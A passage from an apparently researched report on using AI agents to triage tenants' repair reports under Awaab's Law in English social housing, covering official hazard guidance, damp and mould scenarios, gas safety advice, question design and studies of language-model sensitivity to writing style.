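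Suppliers' accuracy figures are harder to use. Richard Brown, founder of the chatbot company Converse360, claims in Housing Technology's *Regulatory compliance via intelligent automation* that AI assistants can understand and respond to more than 95% of enquiries. He names Home Group, East Midlands Housing and Fairhive Homes as customers but does not link the figure to any of them. An agent could also respond fluently to a report and still give it the wrong priority. Unify's *Answer every tenant query instantly* mentions accuracy above 96%, but the figure comes from projected results in a scenario about how a landlord "would use" the product.

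American landlords adopted these tools on a larger scale. By 2024, the New York company EliseAI was serving the owners of about 2.5 million apartments, according to Domus' *In the United States, AI now manages millions of properties* (2024). Its chatbots handle maintenance, complaints and unpaid rent. That figure is the number of apartments, not the number of repair reports the software has sorted.

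None of these landlords or suppliers publishes how often its system gives a dangerous report too low a priority, which is the most important figure for safety. Islington also does not publish how many reports Matti has taken or what share it completes without staff. Loc's article on Ring Verity names no landlord using the line, and the company was offering landlords 30-day pilots. Researchers have tested health chatbots for missed emergencies, but housing has no comparable public results.

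### How widely social landlords use AI

Most AI use in social housing probably doesn't involve taking repair reports. In October 2026, Scottish Housing News' *AI access outpaces adoption across social housing* summarised a Housemark survey with 66 responses from housing associations, councils and the companies that manage council homes. While 59% said all or most of their staff had access to AI tools, only 14% said more than half of staff used them regularly. Seven respondents had a formal AI strategy, 27 were developing one and 15 were planning to.

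The summary gives no figure for how many of these organisations let AI speak to tenants about repairs. Another survey, the Disruptive Innovators Network's *Round One Results*, found that 68% of respondents used AI frequently, mainly for drafting, summarising and administration. The named deployments are therefore probably early examples and may not be typical.

Organisations using the tools also have little evidence that they work. Housemark reports that 65% of housing professionals think AI has improved productivity, but only 21% can demonstrate a financial return. The records behind the tools are another weakness. In May 2026, just 57% of landlords agreed that their IT systems collected and reported Awaab's Law data effectively, according to netMAGmedia's *Housemark reveals confidence gap as landlords prepare for Awaab’s Law duties* (2026). Landlords whose systems cannot track known hazards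 will struggle to find hazards their AI agents have missed.

### The case for the tools, and the objections

The best argument for an AI agent is that some tenants currently reach nobody. Berneslai Homes manages council homes in Barnsley, and its *Contact Centre Performance April 2025 to March 2026 Summary* records 74,819 priority calls. Callers abandoned 6,310 of them, or about 8%, even though the average wait was about two minutes. Some will have rung back or used the website, but others may have given up on reporting something dangerous.

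An agent can answer immediately at any hour and take many calls at the same time. Ring Verity's founder, Jemma O'Neill, argues that it gives "the same safety advice in the same order every time", whereas a tired call handler may skip a question. This consistency helps only if the script is good, and Rochdale Boroughwide Housing's was not. Night-time cover is most useful for emergencies, but Islington's trial excludes them, and Derby offers a transfer to a human adviser only during office hours.

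Ring Verity transcribes each call with a timestamp, which could help establish when a landlord learned of a hazard. Islington deletes its operational records of conversations with Matti within 90 days but keeps the repair record. If someone discovers a hazard four months after the conversation, the council may not be able to check what the tenant originally wrote.

Many objections come from people who want to speak to a person. *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026), published by the American broadcaster NPR in September 2026, reported on a renter who just wanted human help. Landymore, on the technology site Futurism, quoted a complaint that landlords "don't care enough to have a real person talk to me". In Derby, the Conservative group leader Steve Hassall called the assistants a "digital barrier" for elderly and vulnerable residents and for anyone with an urgent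 or complex problem. The council points out that 77% of people who gave feedback on Darcie through its website were positive, but that figure excludes everyone who rang and probably most of those who gave up.

Voice systems can also mishear tenants. The BBC's *Council AI helper struggling to grasp local dialect* reports that Darcie repeatedly misunderstood a radio presenter with a strong Derbyshire accent, even after its upgrade. Mishearing one word, such as "sparking", could change a repair's priority.

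Housing staff are hopeful about AI but don't much trust its accuracy. Leeds University Business School's *Aspirations and applications of AI in social housing* surveyed 220 employees and drew on 50 interviews across 10 housing associations. In results researcher Simon Williams presented in September 2025, 61% agreed that AI would ultimately benefit tenants. Only 20% trusted AI tools to give consistently accurate information, and 37% did not.

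The Regulator of Social Housing has taken a similar position. Scottish Housing News' *Red lines needed to ensure 'inspiring' housing AI innovations continue* (November 2026) covered a Housemark summit where landlords described AI models that had helped cut complaints by a third and were categorising damp and mould cases. Karen Doran, the regulator's director of regulatory engagement, called such work "inspiring" but warned of "AI fever" and said landlords needed red lines. Speakers agreed that humans should always remain in control. Repairs need a more precise rule than this, because staff who see only the agent's summary are unlikely to notice if the agent left out a question.

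### When the reference material is wrong

Landlords commonly give an agent policies and guides to consult. The agent searches them for a relevant passage, then restates it in its own words or uses it to choose a category. If the passage is out of date, the answer will be too, so an agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still give a tenant the wrong deadline.

Material of this kind already exists for Awaab's Law. In early 2024, the government consulted on giving landlords 14 days to investigate a hazard and another seven to begin repairs, according to *Awaab's Law* (2025), a presentation by Simon Thirtle, a partner at the law firm Ward Hadaway. The final regulations instead allow ten working days to investigate and five more to make a significant hazard safe. Brown's September 2025 article for Housing Technology still gave the 14-day and seven-day limits, as does Unify's guide. Both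 recommend AI for tracking the law's deadlines, though neither is evidence that its company's own agents use the wrong figures.

The mistake could go unnoticed for a long time because 14 calendar days and ten working days often end on the same date. They differ for a report made on Saturday 9 January 2027, when the landlord has ten working days, until Friday 22 January, and the old figure of 14 calendar days would give until the 23rd. Confusing beginning repairs with making the home safe is more serious, because an agent relying on the guides might treat a contractor's first visit on the seventh day as enough, when the law requires the danger to be gone by then.

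Unify's guide also describes the ordinary deadlines as applying to damp and mould, which was their full scope only until Phase 2 began on 30 November 2026. If a tenant reported a loose stair rail the following week, an agent using the guide might mark it out of scope. A more capable model might notice that the guide conflicts with a newer document, but it is less likely to notice the error if the landlord has loaded only the guide.

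Landlords can reduce this risk by keeping the deadlines and hazard types in one dated table and using ordinary software to calculate the dates from it. The agent would then only need to identify the hazard and the household's circumstances. Someone would still have to update the table and rerun the tests whenever the law changes, as it will again with Phase 3.

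## Which details should make a report urgent

MHCLG's July 2026 triage guidance is the closest thing landlords have to official instructions for sorting repair reports. The ministry wrote it as a separate annex after feedback on triage, according to *Awaab's Law in the social rented sector*. It has a chapter for each of eight hazard groups. Of the 37 short scenarios in these chapters, 17 are emergencies, 12 are significant hazards and eight are out of scope.

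### Turning the guidance into a procedure

MHCLG wrote the guidance for people, who can read a chapter and use their judgement. A landlord that wants an AI triage agent to follow it has to put the questions in some order. This one fits the guidance fairly well:

1. Does anyone need an emergency service or medical help now?
2. Could the fault seriously harm anyone, whoever lives there?
3. Is someone in the household at greater risk from it, or already ill?
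4. How soon would a reasonable landlord make it safe, using temporary measures if necessary?
5. Is the landlord responsible for the fault?

Responsibility comes last so that a rule about who does the work doesn't lead anyone to overlook a danger, as happened in the ForHousing lead paint case. In one scenario, a tenant's heating fails, but the freeholder maintains the district heating system. The case falls outside Awaab's Law and the landlord should raise it with the freeholder, though the tenant is just as cold as if the landlord were responsible. Fire hazards in the shared parts of a block, such as a missing fire door in a corridor, also fall outside Awaab's Law, but other fire safety legislation covers them.

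### Faults that are urgent in any household

Some faults are emergencies no matter who is at home. MHCLG says this outright about the risk of a gas explosion. Its smoke alarm scenario involves a couple with two young children, but MHCLG says a flat without a working alarm would probably be an emergency whoever lived there. It takes the same view of foul water coming into a bathroom, so the sewage leak in Lambeth would now be an emergency from the first report.

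Exposed live wiring is also on the emergency list. Two of the scenarios, cracks where a balcony meets the building and loose railings on a third-floor walkway, don't describe the household. An agent can escalate faults like these before asking who lives there. It may still need to ask afterwards, for example, whether anyone relies on electrical medical equipment or couldn't leave the flat without help.

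Tenants won't necessarily describe these faults as dangerous. Someone might mention that they took the smoke alarm down because it kept beeping. An uninsulated hot water cylinder above a child's bedroom is also an emergency if it has no thermostat, because it could overheat and explode. A tenant is unlikely to mention the thermostat but might complain that the water comes out boiling. The Hull tenant's scalding water may have had a different cause, but the risk of an explosion was another reason to check it.

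### Everyday phrases that can signal danger

The phrases in this table are invented examples of how a tenant might report each problem.

| Problem | What a tenant might write | How it can cause harm | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas leak | "Funny eggy smell by the cooker" | Gas builds up until a flame or spark ignites it | Use no flames or switches, open windows, turn off the meter unless it is in a cellar, ring 0800 111 999 |
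| Carbon monoxide | "Boiler keeps cutting out and we've all got headaches" | The gas takes the place of oxygen in the blood | Stop using appliances, get everyone outside, ring 0800 111 999, get medical help |
| Electrics | "Socket's gone brown", "I get a tingle off the switch" | Current causes shocks and burns, and a hot connection can start a fire | Don't touch it, turn the power off at the fuse board if that is safe, ring 999 for a fire or serious injury |
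| Water leak | "It's dripping through the light", "the ceiling's got a belly" | Water reaches live wiring, or a soaked ceiling falls | Keep out from underneath, leave the light switch alone, turn off the stopcock if it is safe to reach |
| Structure | "That crack's bigger than last week", "the balcony feels bouncy" | Part of the building gives way or falls on someone | Keep everyone off it and out from under it |
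| Heating loss | "Radiators are stone cold and Mum's 82" | Cold raises blood pressure and strains the heart and lungs | Provide safe temporary heating, get medical help for anyone with symptoms |
| Damp and mould | "Musty smell in the little one's room" | Mould particles in the air irritate and inflame the airways | Ask about breathing, ring 999 if someone is struggling, move the bed to another room if possible |

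The triage guidance covers leaks under whatever the water damages, rather than in their own chapter. A bath that has sunk into a floor with rotten joists is an emergency because it could fall into the kitchen. Worktops too swollen to clean are a significant hygiene hazard. An agent therefore needs to find out where the water is going, which may matter more than how fast it drips.

Structural faults are hard to triage automatically because similar faults can be either emergency or significant hazards. MHCLG lists sagging ceilings and displaced roof tiles as signs of an emergency. But its examples of significant hazards include large sections of ceiling plaster that could fall on a resident, and in one scenario it classes several slipped tiles above a terrace and front door as only significant. The difference is probably whether something is moving now, since the emergency list also includes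 large cracks that appeared suddenly or are quickly getting worse. When a crack appeared and whether it is growing may therefore be more useful to the agent than its width.

### Checking the gas and carbon monoxide advice

For a suspected gas leak, the triage guidance tells landlords to contact the gas emergency line immediately, but it doesn't explain how the household should stay safe in the meantime. National Gas' *Emergency Contacts*, from the company that runs the national gas transmission system, gives the steps in the table. SGN's *What to do if you smell gas*, from a gas network company, agrees with them and explains that turning a switch on or off could ignite the gas. It also warns people not to enter a cellar, even if the meter is there. An agent could therefore cause an explosion by asking someone who smelled gas to try the kitchen light or turn the boiler off and on again.

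Carbon monoxide needs a different response because the household has to leave. National Gas tells people to switch off appliances, open doors and windows, then get out and ring the same number. They should not go back in until the emergency services advise them that they can. They also need immediate medical help, because fresh air alone does not treat the exposure. The NHS's *Carbon monoxide poisoning* asks people to stop using the appliances only if they can, a sensible qualification for someone who already feels dizzy.

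The two sets of advice conflict over switches. If a tenant reports both a smell of gas and headaches, it is probably safest for them to leave without touching any electrical switch and ring from outside.

Carbon monoxide has no smell, and its symptoms resemble a cold or a hangover. Public Health Wales lists clues including other people in the same place feeling ill, feeling better outdoors, and having recently switched on the heating or fitted a new appliance. National Gas adds visible signs of a faulty boiler, such as soot, a weak yellow or orange flame, or a pilot light that blows out easily. The government page *Carbon monoxide general information* lists difficulty thinking clearly as a common symptom, so the person reporting the fault may be less able to explain it.

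MHCLG's triage guidance has no chapter on carbon monoxide, presumably because it isn't one of the Phase 2 hazard groups. But the law has treated a carbon monoxide leak as an emergency since October 2025, and MHCLG's December 2025 guide for tenants lists it as one. If a tenant reports that a boiler keeps cutting out, an agent built only from the triage guidance could classify the problem as excess cold and ask every question in that chapter without asking about headaches, which can be a symptom of carbon monoxide poisoning.

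Carbon monoxide can be a danger even in a home without a gas boiler. The NHS warns about using barbecues and camping stoves indoors, which a household without heating might do to keep warm. An agent handling a heating failure should find out what the household is using for heat instead.

### Faults that depend on who lives there

The same kind of fault can belong to different categories in different homes, and fall hazards show this most clearly. A broken handrail is an emergency for an 80-year-old whose stairs are steep and dark and whose only bathroom is upstairs. A loose landing banister with wide gaps is a significant hazard for a couple in their 20s, and MHCLG notes that a fall would be more likely if children lived there. A loose patio slab that a healthy tenant in their 30s can walk around is out of scope.

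The urgency of a heating failure depends on the weather as well as the tenant. A boiler failure is an emergency for an elderly tenant on a cold January day. In summer, an older tenant with mobility problems and no hot water faces a significant hygiene hazard. MHCLG warns against relying on the season alone, because a cold spell can come at any time of year. Similarly, in the heat chapter, a jammed window on a hot day is an emergency for an elderly tenant with a long-term illness who feels faint, but hot weather without a defect in the home is out of scope.

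The guidance sets no thresholds for the hazards themselves, but it does give age limits for vulnerable groups, and these differ between chapters. The list for damp and mould includes children aged 14 or under, while the list for cold gives under-fives and people aged 65 or over. The chapters on fire and on falls on stairs include older people from the age of 60. An eight-year-old is therefore listed as vulnerable to mould but not to cold, and a 62-year-old to falls on stairs but not to cold. A single "vulnerable" flag on a tenant's record doesn't show which hazards apply, so the agent needs the person's actual age and condition. It also shouldn't treat the lists as complete, because MHCLG doesn't.

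### The five damp and mould scenarios

Damp and mould is the hardest category for an agent because a report can plausibly belong to any of the three levels, which MHCLG illustrates with five scenarios.

| Scenario | The mould | The household | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Widespread, worst in the only bedroom and spreading behind the bed | Pregnant tenant with respiratory symptoms | Emergency |
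| 2 | Throughout the home, worst in a child's bedroom | Family with a young daughter whose asthma it has affected | Emergency |
| 3 | Throughout the home | Two adults with no known conditions, and a concern about health | Significant |
| 4 | Severe in the kitchen, across the ceiling and walls | Tenant often at home because of mobility problems, and worried about their health | Significant |
| 5 | One patch above the shower | Two parents and a grown-up child with no known conditions | Out of scope |

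Scenarios 3 and 5 differ in the extent of the mould, which is widespread in scenario 3 and a single patch in scenario 5. MHCLG considers mould in a bedroom more likely to be significant than mould in a hallway, because people breathe the air in a bedroom for hours every night. In scenario 4, the kitchen mould is more serious because the tenant spends long hours at home. MHCLG also tells landlords to consider how long the mould has been present, but none of the scenarios gives a number of weeks or months, so they don't show how much duration should count.

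Symptoms and vulnerability make a case an emergency. But in both emergency scenarios, a vulnerable person has symptoms and a bedroom has widespread mould, so the scenarios can't show whether any one of these facts would have been enough on its own.

The health risks of damp and mould are well established. According to the triage guidance, damp and mould mainly affect the airways and lungs but can also affect the eyes, skin and mental health, and in the most severe cases they can kill. The government produced *Understanding and addressing the health risks of damp and mould* after the coroner found that housing staff lacked accessible health information, and it stresses the need to respond quickly.

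### Where the definition and the scenarios disagree

MHCLG's definition of a damp and mould emergency covers cases "where the tenant is particularly vulnerable (see below) or is already experiencing symptoms". Its list of vulnerabilities includes being aged 14 or under, pregnancy, mental health conditions, and mobility problems that keep someone indoors. Read literally, the definition makes mould an emergency in any home with a 13-year-old, even if the child has no symptoms, unless the mould is minor enough to be out of scope.

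The scenarios set a higher bar for an emergency. The tenant in scenario 4 has the kind of mobility problem on the list, yet the case is only significant. The chapters on cold and heat also say that a particular vulnerability is enough to make a hazard an emergency, and their examples include breathing problems. But in the scenarios, a tenant with asthma whose window won't close has only a significant cold hazard, and one in an overheated flat has only a significant heat hazard.

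In one MHCLG example, a home with three children under five has a patio with an unguarded 860 mm drop onto flagstones. MHCLG says the children are very likely to use the patio and come to harm, but classes the hazard as significant rather than as an emergency.

Two agents using the same document could therefore assign different levels if one applies the definition literally and the other copies the level of the closest scenario.

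| Report | Literal agent | Scenario-matching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mould across a hallway wall, healthy 13-year-old at home | Emergency, because of the child's age | Significant, because nobody is ill and the mould is not in a bedroom |
| Severe kitchen mould, tenant often indoors because of mobility problems | Emergency, because the condition is on the list | Significant, as in scenario 4 |
| Mould throughout the home, healthy adult with a new cough | Emergency, because of the symptoms | Probably significant, because scenario 3 is the closest match |

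The literal agent would send emergency teams to many homes with children, which has its own drawbacks. The scenario-matching agent makes a more dangerous mistake in the last row. The adult there is coughing, while the adults in scenario 3 are only worried about their health, and no scenario contradicts the rule that symptoms make mould an emergency.

Other sources suggest treating vulnerability as one factor among several. Shelter says in *How Awaab's law changes the rules on hazards in social housing* that an ordinary hazard "might become" an emergency if the tenant is vulnerable. West Berkshire Council tells its tenants that vulnerable occupiers "may" raise a hazard to that level. The government's earlier draft was narrower still. The lawyers Orchard and Mansfield (2025) reported in *Awaab's law guidance outlines compliance requirements* that its example involved both prevalent damp or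 mould and a material impact on a tenant's health.

A workable compromise for mould is to treat a case as an emergency if someone in the home has symptoms, as the definition does, and normally as significant if someone is vulnerable but has no symptoms, as the scenarios do. This rule fits all five mould scenarios but fails for cold. The elderly tenant with the broken boiler in January has no symptoms, but the case is still an emergency because the total loss of heating is so severe. By the same logic, the case of a newborn sleeping in a room with black walls should probably be an emergency even before the baby starts coughing.

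No such rule fully protects a landlord. The guidance is non-statutory, and a court would ask what a reasonable landlord would have done. If a healthy toddler became ill during a ten-day wait, the family's solicitor could cite the definition, and the landlord would have to explain why it had followed the scenarios instead.

### One message, changed one fact at a time

Suppose a tenant writes, "bit of mould behind the cot again, baby's chesty". The tenant mentions a vulnerable person, a possible symptom, the place where that person sleeps and a recurring problem, even though the report sounds like a small cleaning job. The table shows how the compromise rule applies when one fact changes at a time.

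| Change to the message | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Emergency | The baby already has symptoms and sleeps beside the mould |
| The baby is well | Significant | Nightly exposure could make the baby ill, but the patch sounds small and nobody has symptoms. A literal reading gives emergency |
| The baby is struggling to breathe | Emergency, after a 999 call | The baby needs medical help before anyone discusses the repair |
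| The chesty child is 15 | Emergency | A 15-year-old is too old for MHCLG's list, but symptoms count at any age |
| The baby stays only at weekends | Emergency | MHCLG's guide for tenants includes children who are not there every night |
| The mould is new, not back "again" | Emergency | A returning problem suggests a deeper fault, but the baby's exposure tonight is the same |
| The mould covers the whole wall | Emergency | The level stays the same, but the family is more likely to need somewhere else to sleep |
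| The mould is on the bathroom sealant | At least significant | Such mould is usually out of scope, but a chesty baby could mean there is damp elsewhere. A member of staff should check the same day |

Scenario-matching could go wrong even with the original message. The closest emergency example, Scenario 2, involves mould throughout the home, so an agent that gave too much weight to "bit of" might classify the hazard as significant instead. The phrase is weak evidence for that, because the tenant may have seen only the edge of a patch that continues behind the furniture.

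The baby may just have a cold. Neither the tenant nor the agent can tell, and MHCLG doesn't expect landlords to diagnose the cause. The report would be out of scope only if the patch were small and isolated, nobody were ill or at particular risk, and there were no sign of wider damp.

### Why the guidance gives no numbers and asks for no proof

Besides MHCLG's wish for case-by-case judgement, another reason to leave out thresholds is that they would be hard to use at first contact. Many tenants don't own a room thermometer, and nobody can measure mould behind a wardrobe from a text message. Even a number that is easy to collect can mislead, as Rochdale Boroughwide Housing's count of affected rooms did.

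Decisions are less consistent without a benchmark. Verian's research for MHCLG found that some staff lacked confidence in how to weight different vulnerabilities. An AI agent with no benchmark has the same difficulty, and its answer may change with the wording of the report. A landlord could reasonably set its own thresholds if they only raised a report's urgency. For example, a very low thermometer reading could make a report an emergency, but a mild one wouldn't be taken as proof that a sick tenant was safe.

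MHCLG tells landlords to generally take reported vulnerabilities at face value and not to require medical evidence. This is probably because a doctor's letter could easily take longer than the 24 hours the law allows for an emergency. Some tenants may exaggerate to get a faster repair, but the investigator can discover that later by visiting. An agent should therefore not ask for proof of asthma, or lower a report's priority because the tenant has no proof. But it should not take reassurance at face value, because a tenant who writes that everyone is fine may not know that damp can worsen a heart condition.

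MHCLG also advises landlords to concentrate on fixing a problem instead of classifying it, because one problem can involve several hazards. Damp often comes with cold, and an electrical fault can start a fire. An agent can follow this advice by considering every hazard the message might describe and setting the urgency by the most urgent one, even if the repair system accepts only one fault code. The office can correct the code after the home is safe.

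## Finding out what the tenant has not said

The tenant who reported mould behind the cot also mentioned that the baby was chesty. Another parent in the same flat might write only that the back bedroom smells musty, and the agent can't take account of a baby nobody has mentioned. Verian found that landlords sometimes missed a vulnerability at first contact, so the agent needs a reliable way to ask about vulnerabilities.

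### Why first messages leave out the most important fact

Tenants usually report what they want fixed, and many would describe how the problem affects them only if asked. Someone with a broken boiler asks for an engineer and may not think to explain how the family is coping without heat. Wordnerds' *How do you prepare for the Welsh HHSRS hazard rollout* (2026) gives the example "My kids are sleeping in their coats", which conveys the danger much better than "no heating".

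Other tenants don't know that a fact matters. MHCLG warns that tenants may be unaware of circumstances that make a fire risk worse, and the *Awaab law Test and Learn research report executive summary* noted signs that tenants' awareness of the law was low. A parent who doesn't know that a child's asthma affects the deadline has little reason to mention the asthma when reporting mould.

Some tenants expect the landlord to blame them. In May 2023, 140 members of a government panel of social housing residents joined an online discussion about repairs. Of those who had asked for a hazard repair in the previous five years, 62% had difficulties, according to the panel's report, *Repairs, maintenance and Awaab's Law* (2025). Members described landlords dismissing their requests or blaming residents for damp. The panel doesn't represent all tenants, but these accounts suggest why someone might play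 down a problem. A tenant who has lived with mould for a year may not mention how long it has been there, in case it looks like neglect.

Tenants writing in a second language may also leave out symptoms because they know the words for "boiler" and "broken" but not for "wheezing" or "tingling". MHCLG planned to translate its guide for tenants into Punjabi, Urdu, Arabic, Romanian, Polish and Bangla.

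Tenants who have reported a problem before may assume the landlord remembers. *Responding to mould and damp* (Sherriff and Martin, 2026) drew on 582 survey responses and 41 interviews with social tenants in Greater Manchester whose homes had received work to tackle damp. Many had reported problems regularly but struggled to get a clear response or a lasting repair. By the fifth report, a tenant might just write "it's back". A tenant may also have told the landlord everything without any one person there having heard it all. Wordnerds describes a tenant who rings about a cold room, mentions a damp patch in a survey a week later, then emails about a mouldy wall.

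### Why a knowledgeable model still has to ask

A language model that can recognise every danger sign may still miss a hazard if the tenant doesn't mention one. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025; randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026) compared language models working alone with members of the public who used them to judge medical scenarios. The models' clinical knowledge did not carry over to their interactions with people. Like those members of the public, tenants have to decide what to tell the model without knowing which details it needs.

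Written test cases can hide this difficulty. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that whoever writes a test case does much of the sorting by choosing which facts to include. In its experiments with a health chatbot, more natural conversation raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, while requiring the model to answer with one of four letters caused failures in some cases. A repair system might cause similar failures if it makes the agent choose a fault code right after the first message.

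### The order of the questions

MHCLG's triage guidance lists 36 prompts, three to six for each hazard group, and describes them as a guide to conversation rather than a checklist. It isn't safe for an agent to read them out in order, because only the chapters on falls and electrics begin with a question about immediate risk. The fire chapter begins with how long the risk has been present, which is a poor first question for a tenant who can smell burning.

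This order uses the same prompts but deals with danger first.

| Step | What the agent might ask | What the answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Immediate danger | "Is anyone hurt, ill or struggling to breathe? Is there a smell of gas or burning, an alarm, sparks, water near electrics, or anything that might fall?" | Whether the household needs to get out or ring an emergency service |
| 2. The fault | "Where is it, how far has it spread, when did it start, and is it getting worse?" | How severe the hazard is and whether people can avoid it |
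| 3. Health | "Has anyone felt unwell since it started, even slightly?" | Whether the hazard may already be causing harm |
| 4. The household | "Who lives or regularly stays there, and how old are they? Is anyone pregnant, disabled or living with a health condition?" | Whether someone is at greater risk |
| 5. Anything else | "Is there anything else about your home or the people in it that worries you?" | Whether the agent has missed a hazard |
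| 6. Records | Usually nothing, unless the records disagree with the tenant | Whether earlier repairs have failed or the landlord already knows of a risk |

If the tenant reports a danger at step 1, the agent should give the safety advice before asking for a name, address or tenancy number, so that someone who smells gas doesn't stay in the kitchen looking for a rent statement. On the phone, the agent should split the first question in two, because few people can remember seven dangers read out in a row.

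At step 2, the agent should also ask whether anyone has stopped using a room. Some of the tenants Sherriff and Martin studied had avoided bedrooms and bathrooms until the landlord treated the damp. So "Nobody sleeps in there" may mean that someone has already stopped sleeping there because of the mould.

The health question should be about symptoms rather than diagnoses. In the Greater Manchester survey, 63% of respondents said damp, mould or condensation had affected someone's health at home, but only 40% of that group had talked to a health professional about it. If an agent asked whether a doctor had linked the illness to the mould, most of the affected households would have to answer no. These tenants had all qualified for help with damp, so the figures are probably higher than they would be for social tenants generally.

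MHCLG recommends open questions, such as whether there is anything the landlord should know about the people in the home. These let tenants raise something unexpected, but they work only if tenants know what is relevant, so the agent should ask specific questions first. It should avoid asking whether anyone is "vulnerable", since a healthy pregnant woman or the parent of a child with an inhaler may not use that word.

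Some of the official prompts could sound like accusations. The cold chapter suggests asking how often the tenant uses the heating, which helps distinguish a weak heating system from one that is switched off. But some of the Greater Manchester tenants were limiting their heating because they couldn't afford it. The agent could first explain that it is trying to find out whether the heating can keep the home warm.

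### Checking the landlord's own records

The agent should then compare the tenant's answers with the landlord's records, which it can search while the tenant is typing. It should still ask who lives in the home, because the records may be wrong, as they were for Awaab's family. A useful search would cover earlier repairs, inspections, complaints and survey comments, as well as letters from doctors, social workers or schools. The Housing Ombudsman's *Complaints involving Awaab’s Law landlord expectations* lists call and email records, system notes and inspection records among the evidence the Ombudsman examines, so a warning in any of these could count against a landlord that overlooked it.

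The search can also change the deadline. The Housing Ombudsman looks for evidence of an earlier report, and if there was one, the landlord's time may have started before the tenant's latest message.

If the landlord has already investigated the hazard, the agent needs to ask what has changed since then. Under the government's 2025 draft guidance, now replaced, a landlord did not have to investigate the same matter again unless there had been a material change. A tenant who writes only "still mouldy" may not have reported a material change, such as the mould reaching the cot.

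When the tenant's account differs from the record, the agent should assume the more dangerous version is true until somebody checks. If the file lists a child with asthma and the tenant doesn't mention a child, the agent should ask again who lives there. It shouldn't reveal the child's condition, because the person writing might be a neighbour or a former partner.

### When to stop asking

The agent should stop asking about urgency once it has enough information to treat the report as an emergency. It may still need to ask for the address or how to get into the building, but staff can wait until they have arranged help to find out how long the mould has been there.

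It should also stop, and pass the report to a person, in four situations where more questions are unlikely to help:

- **The tenant stops replying.** The agent should keep the report open at the most urgent level that the facts could reasonably support. Someone should ring within minutes if the tenant mentioned burning, or the same day if the message was about a musty room. The Housing Ombudsman tells landlords not to close a repair job because they couldn't get into the home, and an unanswered chat deserves the same treatment.
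- **The answers conflict.** If a tenant says everyone is well but later mentions that a son is off school with his chest, the agent can ask one clarifying question. If that doesn't settle it, the agent should assume the boy is ill.
- **The tenant is distressed.** A frightened or confused person may not be able to answer accurately, and confusion can itself be a symptom of carbon monoxide poisoning.
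- **The tenant asks for a person.** The agent should not make them finish the questions first. It can give any urgent safety advice while it connects the call.

Each of these rules applies when the agent lacks information it needs, so a low priority is only a guess. A landlord concerned that the rules will send too many conversations to staff would be right to count how many they send.

### The same report, handled badly and well

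Suppose a tenant writes, "Back bedroom smells musty. Can I get it repainted?"

A badly designed agent replies that tenants do their own decorating, then asks whether she dries clothes indoors. She says she sometimes does in winter. It asks whether anyone in the home is vulnerable, and she says no, they're all fine. The agent sends her a leaflet about condensation and closes the report. She answered every question honestly, but the landlord still doesn't know about the danger.

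A better agent first asks whether anyone is struggling to breathe or feels ill, and whether there is any sign of gas, burning or water near the electrics. The tenant says no, it's just the smell. The agent asks where the smell is strongest and what she can see there. She moves the wardrobe and finds the wall behind it black. The agent asks whether anyone sleeps in the room, or used to. "My son did, but he's in with me now because he kept coughing." It asks how old he is and whether he is still coughing. He is six, uses an inhaler and coughs most nights.

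The agent stops asking questions and treats the report as an emergency. It tells her to keep him out of the room, ring 999 if he struggles to breathe, and use NHS 111 for other medical advice. Then it passes the case to staff and notes that, according to the records, she reported condensation on the same wall last winter. The agent has asked only four or five questions, but asking who used to sleep in the room led her to mention the cough.

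She first said nobody was ill, which was wrong. She probably thought the question meant seriously ill, or had got used to the cough. So the agent should ask about health again after learning about the fault, even if the tenant has already said everyone is well.

### How a tenant's writing style can change the result

A model may treat two tenants who give the same facts differently because of how they write. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this with medical messages in *The Medium is the Message*. They took 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit and changed each in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts alone. Some changes altered the patient's gender, and others altered tone, spelling or layout. Four language models answered each version three times.

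The researchers then checked whether the models were more likely to advise patients to manage at home. The models' answers vary even when the message stays the same, so the researchers subtracted the change they saw when they asked the original question again. The table shows the remaining increase in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Rise in self-care advice | Rise in wrong self-care advice |
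|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or colourful language | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| All lower case | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Extra spaces | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain or anxious language | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |

The last column covers only cases for which the researchers had a clinician's answer, so the two figures in a row are not directly comparable. The study also relied on one language model to rewrite the tone and classify the answers. Some rewrites may have changed the meaning slightly, although this could not have happened with the lower-case messages.

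Asking more questions may not solve the problem. In simulated conversations based on a separate set of medical cases, Gourabathina and colleagues found that similar changes reduced diagnostic accuracy by about seven percentage points. The test did not measure judgments of urgency.

Later research supports the general finding but not the direction of the error. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment advice with gender and language style more than clinicians did. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten doctors, and most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did. In cases where the doctors' majority advice stayed the same after the rewording, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points and that of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell by 13, while the doctors' accuracy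 rose by 0.8.

All these models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, and none of the studies involved repairs, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a current repairs agent. But a landlord can't assume that a new model will be cautious, because tone pushed some models towards too little care and others towards too much. A tenant who writes "this ceiling is doing my head in, it's like Niagara in here" should get the same priority as one who politely reports a heavy leak.

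The agent could list the facts in plain terms and set the urgency from that list. This might reduce the effect of the tenant's tone, but the landlord would have to test it, since tone could also influence which facts the agent lists. Staff should still be able to see the original message, in case the agent left something out.

### Do the questions put tenants off?

Long questionnaires could discourage people from reporting hazards. In the residents' panel, 5% of members had not asked for a hazard repair even though they felt they needed one. The panel's report doesn't link this to the number of questions, but it describes long phone waits and unanswered emergency lines. One resident rang for several hours on a Sunday morning before contacting the police and fire brigade. An agent that answered immediately would have been an improvement for that resident, even if it asked five questions.

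The risk is still real, but the agent can reduce it by recording the report as soon as the first message arrives, so a tenant who gives up halfway has still reported the problem. It can also leave out any question whose answer wouldn't change the response. If a tenant reports a loose cupboard handle, the agent needs to do the danger check and perhaps ask one more question, but it doesn't need to ask about the tenant's health.

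### Privacy

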